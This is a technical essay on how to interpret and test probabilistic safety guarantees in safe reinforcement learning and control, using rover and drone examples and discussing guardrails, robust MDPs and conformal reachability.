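A Bayesian needs only the combined probability to make a single decision. Suppose two ledges lead to the same goal. On the dusty ledge, the rover slips and falls on 1% of crossings. The cracked ledge either always holds the rover or always collapses, and the operators put the probability that it collapses at 1%. If a lost rover costs $10 million, the expected loss from one crossing is $100,000 on either ledge.

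Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, defends this view using the example of nuclear power plants. Howard imagines a definitive number, which an analyst would assign as the probability of a failure if she knew it. If she is unsure of that number, consistency requires her to use its mean as the probability of a single failure. She should also use the mean for any decision she must make without further information.

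Some control methods use a similar combined risk level. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) draws one region around a system's predicted outputs and assigns a single risk level to noise and estimation error together. The region's squared size is proportional to 1, which accounts for noise, plus a term for estimation error that depends on the planned inputs. A controller can therefore reduce the estimation error term by choosing inputs whose effects are known more precisely, though both terms count towards the same limit.

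Risk analysts can also report the whole distribution of the definitive number. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues describe this as the most general of three formats that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, who called it "probability of frequency". A reader can easily calculate the combined probability from the distribution, but can't do the reverse.

### When the average hides the truth

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, argue against relying on the average probability of harm. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if it is too likely to cause harm. They compare the system's possible theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Suppose nine of ten equally credible members put the probability of harm at zero and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10%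 would allow the action, even though the tenth member may be right.

Their alternative uses the highest harm probability predicted by any sufficiently plausible theory. The learner ranks theories by posterior probability, then divides each theory's posterior by the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theories for which this ratio reaches a threshold. If the threshold is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1−δ. The highest prediction on the list is then at least the true probability of harm.

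This restores the two levels, but the list can be very long. The paper's experiment starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so δ = 0.05 requires a threshold below 0.00005. The learner chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a limit. With a threshold near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With intermediate thresholds, it did about as well as a guardrail using the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite.

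Howard's argument still applies to someone who must act once with no chance to learn more. A guardrail is different because it evaluates many actions, and a theory that underestimates one danger may underestimate many others. The experiment also shows why a limit on each action is not enough. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted a harm probability of up to 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% probability of causing harm. The experiment doesn't show, however, that the benefits of caution always outweigh its drawbacks.

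### What happens over many runs

The dusty and cracked ledges have the same combined probability, but they differ greatly if the rover has to cross 100 times:

| | Dusty ledge | Cracked ledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of one crossing | 1% | 1% |
| Probability that all 100 crossings succeed | 37% | 99% |
| Average number of falls if a new rover replaces each lost one | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of the next crossing after a fall | 1% | 100% |

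The first crossing of the cracked ledge shows whether all later crossings are safe, so an operator with a single rover should prefer that ledge. An operator who sent 100 rovers across at once would lose one on average on either ledge, but would run a 1% risk of losing them all on the cracked one.

In general, the probability of n successes in a row is

E[ (1 − q_P(π))ⁿ ],

which depends on how q varies between environments as well as on its mean. It is never less than (1−q̄)ⁿ. Treating the combined probability as a fresh risk on every run therefore gives a cautious estimate of the chance of avoiding all accidents. This assumes that the policy stays the same and that the runs are independent once the environment is fixed.

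Most real cases lie between the two ledges. Suppose the risk per crossing is 0.1% with probability 90% and 9.1% with probability 10%, which again averages 1%. After one fall, the operators should suspect the riskier case, and the probability of a fall on the next crossing rises to 8.3%. Howard makes the same point about power plants, where one plant's failure can greatly increase the probability that analysts must assign to the failure of another in the same group.

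#### Ten thousand episodes

The same distinction explains why a small α can be more dangerous than a much larger δ. Suppose a learner runs 10,000 episodes, each with a violation probability of exactly α = 0.001. The expected number of accidents is ten, and the probability of none is about 0.005%. Now suppose outcomes are not random and the learner's guarantee has δ = 0.05, as in safe Bayesian optimization. The probability of no accidents in all 10,000 episodes is then at least 95%, because a single confidence event covers the whole run.

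If a guarantee has both numbers, Boole's inequality gives

Pr[any violation in N runs] ≤ δ + Nα.

The chance of any accident in N episodes is at most δ + Nα, because δ counts once and α counts in every episode. With δ = 0.05, α = 0.001 and N = 10,000, this bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The average number of accidents can be much larger than Nα = 10, because a learner with wrong bounds may have an accident in every episode. The average is at most 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 510, of which 500 come from δ. So α matters more for the chance of any accident, while δ matters more for the worst-case average number.

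#### Allowances that shrink

A designer can limit the risk of the whole run by giving each episode an allowance α_n and making the allowances add up to a fixed total A. The probability of any violation is then at most δ + A. If the number of episodes is known, the allowances can be equal. For A = 5% and 10,000 episodes, each episode gets 0.0005%. If the number is unknown, the allowances can shrink in proportion to 1/n², like the shares of δ that Srinivas and colleagues gave to successive rounds. With the same A, the first episode gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

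These allowances are useful only if the learner can reduce its risk. On the 50-step ledge, even slow driving carries a risk of about 1% per crossing. Under the shrinking schedule, the rover can cross once and must stay at home from then on. Equal shares of 1% would permit five crossings, but no schedule with a total of 5% could permit many more.

Experience with the same policy doesn't solve the problem either. After n crossings without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, while the allowance falls in proportion to 1/n². After 99 such crossings, the bound is about 3%, and the next allowance is 0.0003%. To keep exploring, the learner needs a much less risky policy, or outside knowledge that proves its current policy is safer than its record of crossings can show.

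### A fixed unknown is not fresh noise

Treating a fixed unknown as a new risk each time makes the forecast for the two ledges too pessimistic, but the same mistake can make a forecast of motion far too optimistic.

Suppose a rover drifts sideways as it drives. The drift per step has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 metres, and the operators want to know whether the rover will be more than 0.3 metres off course after 100 steps.

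| Source of the drift | Standard deviation after 100 steps | Probability of being more than 0.3 metres off course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bent axle, with the same unknown drift at every step | 1 metre | 76% |
| Dust, with a new drift at every step | 0.1 metres | 0.27% |

Both models give the same distribution for one step. But the dust pushes the rover left on some steps and right on others, so much of the drift cancels out, whereas the bent axle always pushes it the same way. If the rover has a bent axle and the operators simulate dust, they underestimate the risk by a factor of about 280.

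*On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) identifies this mistake in four published control methods, one of them designed for safe exploration. The methods replaced fixed but unknown parameters with Brownian motion, which adds new, independent noise at every moment. In the simplest case, an unknown constant speed with variance 1 gives a position with variance t² at time t, while Brownian motion gives variance t. The Brownian variance is therefore too large before t = 1 and too small afterwards.

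Feedback does not necessarily remove the error. Lew and colleagues consider a system that grows or shrinks at an unknown rate, with a controller that makes it shrink if the rate is near its average. If the rate is fixed, there is a 16% chance that it is too high for the controller to counteract and the system grows without limit. If Brownian motion replaces the fixed rate, the system settles down with probability 1. Proving that the noise version is stable therefore does not prove that the real system is. They leave open whether the noise version is conservative for some tasks, and conjecture that an ordinary feedback controller may handle a fixed unknown better over long periods.

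The same error is easy to make with Gaussian-process models. A planner typically uses the model to predict the next state and its uncertainty, and repeats this at each step. Treating these predictions as independent ignores the fact that they all describe one fixed function. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) compares predictions with and without the independence assumption over 20,000 simulated trajectories. In one system, the state keeps 95% of its value at each step and receives an uncertain push. In the long run, a constant push with standard deviation σ contributes 20σ to the spread of the state, but a push redrawn at each step contributes only 3.2σ. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) also traces errors in earlier trajectory predictions to the independence assumption.

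One remedy is to treat every simulated prediction as a new data point, so that the model's predictions stay consistent when the simulated rover returns to a place it has already visited. Hewing and colleagues show that this reproduces the true distribution of trajectories, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. Another method needs less computation. It draws an approximate version of the whole function at the start and uses it throughout the trajectory. In their examples, the results were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

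*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws a finite number of possible dynamics functions, plans with all of them, and discards those that new data contradict. It leaves a less conservative treatment of aleatoric noise for future work.

### Worst case over parameters, probability over noise

All these combined probabilities require a prior. Suppose a rover's risk of falling is 0.1% with a light payload and 5% with a heavy one. The combined risk is 0.59% if the heavy payload has a prior probability of 10%, and 2.55% if its prior probability is 50%. An operator who has no information about the payload has no good reason to choose either prior.

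Badings and colleagues avoid this choice for the drone of unknown mass by taking the worst case over the mass and using probabilities only for the wind. In the notation of the two-level guarantee, this becomes

Pr[ q_m(π) ≤ α for every mass m in the interval ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where q_m(π) is the probability that the drone fails its task when its mass is m.

#### Counting boxes

The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions. For each sample of the wind, it computes a box that contains every next state the drone could reach, whatever its mass. It then counts boxes to bound the probability of landing in a given region. Suppose 70 of 100 boxes lie entirely inside the region and another 20 lie partly inside. The estimated probability is then between 70% and 90%. More wind samples would make these two figures more accurate but not close the gap between them, because the gap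 comes from the unknown mass.

The method also widens each interval to allow for sampling error. With L regions and M actions, there are at most 2LM bounds, so the method limits each bound's failure probability to δ/(2LM). By Boole's inequality, the probability that any bound fails is then at most δ. For 480 regions, 480 actions, 20,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin on an upper bound is only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single bound. A planner then chooses the policy with the highest success probability under the least favourable transition probabilities in the intervals.

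To isolate the effect of the mass, Badings and colleagues tested the drone with almost no wind. They called a controller unsafe if its success rate in simulation was below the rate computed in advance. When the true mass was at the edge of the interval, controllers that assumed a mass of 1 kg were unsafe from 6% of starting states. Controllers that allowed for every mass in the interval were safe from all starting states, even when the true mass was somewhat outside the interval.

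#### Can the worst case change at every step?

Worst-case planning also requires an assumption about whether the unknown transition probabilities stay fixed. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the problem as a game against "nature", which picks the least favourable probabilities. When the learner repeats an action in the same state, nature must make the same choice under static rules but can choose again under dynamic rules.

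Here, allowing the unknown probabilities to change over time cannot make the forecast too optimistic, because the possibilities considered still include the probabilities staying fixed. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) notes that the dynamic value is a lower bound on the static one. The two are equal if the learner's policy depends only on the current state and the unknown probabilities for different states and actions do not constrain each other.

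A payload does connect the risks on different slopes. Suppose a heavy payload lowers the risk on a sandy slope from 5% to 1% but raises it on a rocky slope from 1% to 5%. The risk of crossing both slopes is then about 6%, whether the payload is heavy or light. A planner that takes the worst case on each slope separately gets 9.8%, which would require the rover to be light on sand and heavy on rock. The intervals that Badings and colleagues use don't capture such connections either, so their guarantee is valid but may be stricter than necessary.

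A planner can preserve the connection by listing a few complete environments, such as one for each possible payload, and requiring that the same one hold throughout. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that the best policies then generally must remember past events and choose some actions at random, which makes planning much harder. If the operators know how often each payload occurs, they can instead assign probabilities to the environments and calculate a combined risk, but they must draw the payload once per mission, not at every step.

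## How can each promise be recognised and tested?

The claim that a learner is "safe with high probability" fits many different theorems. Five questions about a theorem usually settle what its probability means:

1. What is fixed? A probability about a fixed fact, such as which ground is firm, is a confidence level.
2. What is random? If chance affects only the measurements, δ is the only probability the theorem needs. If chance also affects where actions lead, the theorem has to limit the risk of a trajectory or rule out harmful outcomes altogether.
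3. Which period does the probability cover? The position of "for all" decides this. A 95% probability that all steps are safe is a much stronger promise than a 95% probability for each step.
4. Does the guarantee cover learning? Some theorems apply only to the policy that the learner returns at the end.
5. Which assumptions does the proof use? The stated probability does not include the chance that one of them is false.

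### The questions applied to CoLSafe-MDP

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm for a rover on a grid of unknown terrain. It builds on SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process algorithm from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020). The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP instead estimates a cell's safety by averaging the measurements within a distance λ of it, so each new measurement takes a constant amount of computation.

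The error of this average is less than Lλ plus a noise term. L is the Lipschitz constant, and Lλ allows for differences in the terrain within the distance λ. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 cells (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise scale 0.04, δ = 0.05), the error bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More data do not reduce Lλ, so the bound never falls below 0.08.

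The rover enters a cell only if the cell is safe, reachable and returnable, as in SafeMDP. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, g(s_t) is at or above the safety threshold for all t ≥ 0.

| Question | Answer for CoLSafe-MDP |
| --- | --- |
| What is fixed? | The safety of each cell, its reward, and where each action leads. The learner knows only where actions lead. |
| What is random? | The errors in the measurements of safety and reward |
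| Which period does the probability cover? | All steps together, without a time limit |
| Does the guarantee cover learning? | Yes, both the exploration phase and the later phase in which the rover collects reward |
| Which assumptions does the proof use? | A safe starting set, a known L for both functions, a known noise scale, and deterministic moves |

The probability is therefore purely a confidence level, and the theorem has no α. If the wheels could slip, the proof would fail at the same point as SafeMDP's.

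The 5% bound on the probability of a violation is looser than it needs to be. The confidence event includes the bounds on reward, which have no effect on safety. The proof divides δ equally among the 800 combinations of a cell and a function, so the safety bounds use only half of it. By the same argument, the probability of a violation is at most 2.5%.

The experiments provide much less information about δ than the theorem does. On a 40-by-40 grid of Mars terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees, CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. Murali and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated the experiment. They also gave SNO-MDP a constant interval multiplier of about 2, the kind of shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues criticized in SafeOpt, so the violation isn't evidence against SNO-MDP's theorem. The results table lists 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for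 SNO-MDP, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure can't be a count of distinct cells.

### Two promises, two experiments

Testing the confidence level requires repeating the whole learning process, because a single run contains only one confidence event. For the allowed risk, the test has to run the same policy repeatedly.

| | Testing the confidence level 1−δ | Testing the allowed risk α |
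| --- | --- | --- |
| One trial | A complete learning run from the beginning | One trajectory |
| What stays the same | The learner's settings and, for a frequentist claim, the environment | The policy and the environment |
| What changes between trials | All the noise in the data and, for a Bayesian claim, the environment, drawn afresh from the prior | The chance events along the trajectory |
| What counts as a failure | The learner runs a policy that breaks the promise | The trajectory breaks the safety condition |
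| Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence | 59 for δ ≤ 0.05 | 2,995 for α ≤ 0.001 |

Both sample sizes come from the same calculation as for clean steps on the ledge. To show that the failure rate is at most p, the number n of failure-free trials must satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p),

which gives 59 for p = 0.05 and 2,995 for p = 0.001.

A learner or policy whose true failure rate is only just within the promised limit will usually fail such a test. A learner with a true failure rate of 1% has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. A policy with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trajectories without one. The test can continue after a failure if the operators fix the number of trials in advance. For a policy with k failures in N trajectories, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025)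 models the safety probability with a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1. With one failure, certifying α ≤ 0.001 takes about 4,740 trajectories instead of 2,995.

For CoLSafe-MDP, the confidence test would take about 35 minutes, because it needs 59 runs and one run on the Mars terrain took about 36 seconds. These runs would test δ only on that terrain, whereas the theorem covers every terrain that meets the assumptions. The risk test would be pointless because a fixed policy with deterministic moves follows the same path every time, so all 2,995 trajectories would succeed or all would fail.

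#### Testing a two-level guarantee

A two-level guarantee is harder to test because a learning run can fail without an accident. A run fails if the learner follows a policy whose violation probability exceeds α, and a few trajectories may not reveal this. In a simulator with a known kernel, the backward recursion gives the violation probability exactly, and 59 learning runs are enough for the test.

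Without a known kernel, the operators have to nest one experiment inside the other. Suppose they test the final policy of each learning run on 2,995 trajectories. A policy above the limit passes up to 5% of the time, which raises the number of learning runs needed from 59 to 62. The operators then need a total of 185,690 trajectories without a violation, and these test only the final policies, while the guarantee applies to every policy that the learner runs along the way.

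#### Why averages over seeds are not enough

Reinforcement-learning papers commonly report violation rates averaged over several random seeds. A seed determines the learner's random choices, the noise in its data and the chance events in every trajectory. In some benchmarks it also determines the layout of the environment.

As with the dusty and cracked ledges, an average of 5% can come from accidents in about 5% of the episodes in every run, or from a few runs in which every episode has an accident. The number of accidents for each seed would distinguish the two. With 20 seeds of 1,000 episodes, nearly all the counts would lie between 30 and 70 in the first case, and each would be 0 or 1,000 in the second.

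Pooling the episodes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all 20 seeds are free of violations, there are 20 clean learning runs, which show that δ is at most 14%. Ten clean runs show that it is at most 26%, and five show only that it is at most 45%. Treating the episodes as 20,000 successful trials would put the risk below 0.015%, but that figure is unjustified because the episodes come from many different policies and only 20 learning runs.

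### Validation on fresh trajectories

Lu and Yi's algorithm for randomized policies tests whether the risk of a violation is within the allowed limit. Their Bellman distributional certificates don't cover these policies. A policy may look safer on its training trajectories than it is, because it has adapted to them, so the algorithm draws new trajectories and uses them only for the test. The policy is fixed during the test, so each new trajectory is an independent trial with the same violation probability.

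In the notation used here, the number of validation trajectories for each constraint is

M = ⌈ 2 ln(2m/δ) / ρ² ⌉,

where m is the number of constraints and ρ is a margin that the user chooses. For one constraint, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, M is 73,778. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the observed violation rate q̂ is then within ρ/2 of the true probability, with probability at least 1−δ. The algorithm accepts the policy only if

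q̂ + ρ/2 ≤ α.

Otherwise it returns "unresolved" and no policy. The probability that it accepts a policy whose risk exceeds α is at most δ. If the risk is at most α−ρ, it accepts the policy with probability at least 1−δ. For risks between these two values, the theorem does not determine which result is more likely.

In the paper's example, α is 13% and ρ is 0.0035, which requires 602,267 trajectories. The observed rate was 12.617%, and adding ρ/2 gave 12.792%, so the algorithm accepted the policy. The true probability was 12.601%. Training had used 168 million trajectories, so validation increased the number of trajectories by less than 0.4%.

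The formula is much less efficient for small risks. With α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.0005, it requires about 29.5 million trajectories, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that a rare event's frequency varies little. A policy that never fails could pass the simpler test with 2,995 trajectories.

The option to return no policy is essential to the guarantee, but users who get no policy may be tempted to try again. If they train and test ten candidates with δ = 0.05 each, the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy can approach 40%. To keep that probability at 5%, they would have to use δ = 0.005 for each test.

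Validation also runs the risk that it measures. The 602,267 trajectories in the example would have included about 76,000 violations, which are harmless in a simulator. Like the certificates, the guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns.

### Conformal reachability

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) checks a policy by predicting which states it could lead to. Its algorithm, ReCORS, trains a neural network to predict the next state, then runs this model forward under the policy from a given starting state and adds a margin for error around each predicted state. The predicted states and their margins form a tube like the one Lew and colleagues use for the spacecraft. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the starting state passes.

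Conformal prediction calibrates the width of the tube by comparing the model's predictions with real trajectories that were not used in training. For example, if total miscoverage over 50 steps may be at most 10%, Boole's inequality allows 0.2% per step. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the margin at each step is the second-largest error observed at that step. ReCORS can also calibrate the largest weighted error over the whole trajectory, which requires only one margin calculation. The two methods gave almost the same result in most of the experiments.

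The tube check then runs from N new starting states, and v is the fraction that pass. The theorem states that a whole trajectory is safe with probability at least

( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) × (1−ε) × (1−δ),

where ε is the miscoverage level. The formula counts three sources of uncertainty: the random starting state, the gap between the model's predictions and what happens, and the limited number of starting states checked. The gap between prediction and outcome has two causes, which ε does not separate. One is the model's mistakes, which recur whenever the system starts from the same place, and the other is chance in the environment. The formula also multiplies by 1−δ, so the result is a single combined probability instead of a two-level guarantee.

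The experiments used ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the certified probability is only

0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 82.9%.

The theorem therefore allows a violation in up to 17.1% of runs. To certify a risk of 0.1%, δ itself would have to be below 0.001.

Within this ceiling, ReCORS certified longer runs than five other methods across seven simulated environments. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds of motion, while none of the others had one beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods matched it on drone tasks, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

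The theorem also requires the tube to be reliable from every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees reliability only on average over starting states. The errors could be concentrated in starting states that pass the check. Subtracting ε instead of multiplying by 1−ε would remove this problem and lower the best possible result by only 0.3 percentage points.

Counting violations directly could give a much stronger guarantee from the same data. The calibration trajectories are real runs of the policy, and if none of the 1,000 contains a violation, the risk is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the tubes also show which starting states are doubtful, and the learner can use them in training to steer the policy away from danger.

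#### Keeping the two levels separate

Conformal prediction can also give a two-level guarantee. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that the usual guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, the computed tube's coverage falls below the target 43.6% of the time.

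The method fixes this with a wider margin. It uses the second-largest of the 100 errors, where ordinary conformal prediction would use the fifth-largest. With 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data, the tube then contains a new trajectory at every step with probability at least 95%. This guarantee needs at least 59 calibration trajectories, by the same calculation as for the learning runs, and with exactly 59 the method uses the largest error. This minimum doesn't depend on the length of the run, because each trajectory contributes only its largest error across all steps.

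### If the environment changes afterwards

If a rockfall alters the terrain after CoLSafe-MDP has explored it, the certificates still describe the old terrain, and the algorithm can't withdraw them because it never loosens a bound. The rover needs a new safe starting set and has to learn again. The theorem covers this second run if its assumptions hold for the new terrain, but 59 clean runs on the old terrain don't test the guarantee on the new one.

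When the distribution of trajectories shifts, the damage to a test of the allowed risk depends on the size of the shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability changes by more than some amount, a conformal guarantee weakens by at most that amount, whether it is an average over calibration sets or a two-level guarantee. The violation probability of a fixed policy also changes by at most that amount. In Lu and Yi's example, the upper bound was 12.79% and the limit was 13%, which leaves room for a change of only 0.21 percentage points.

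Small changes at each step can add up. If a dust storm raises the probability of a slip by 0.001 per step, a 50-step crossing that passed the test for α = 0.001 now carries a risk of about 5%.

Conformal tubes have the same weakness. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives denser traffic and poorer visibility as examples of changes that can invalidate a guarantee for a vehicle. The learner can also cause such a change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that new safety margins lead to new control policies, which may alter the distribution of errors that the calibration measured. If ReCORS updates its policy after calibration, it needs new calibration trajectories.

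Huang and colleagues reduce this dependence by feeding the controller's actual inputs into the model before they measure its errors. The errors then depend on the controller and the starting states only through inaccuracies in the model. In their experiments, the tubes' average coverage stayed above 99% when the controller and starting states both changed, while tubes calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. But the method assumes that the noise keeps the same distribution, so stronger winds would still require new calibration data.
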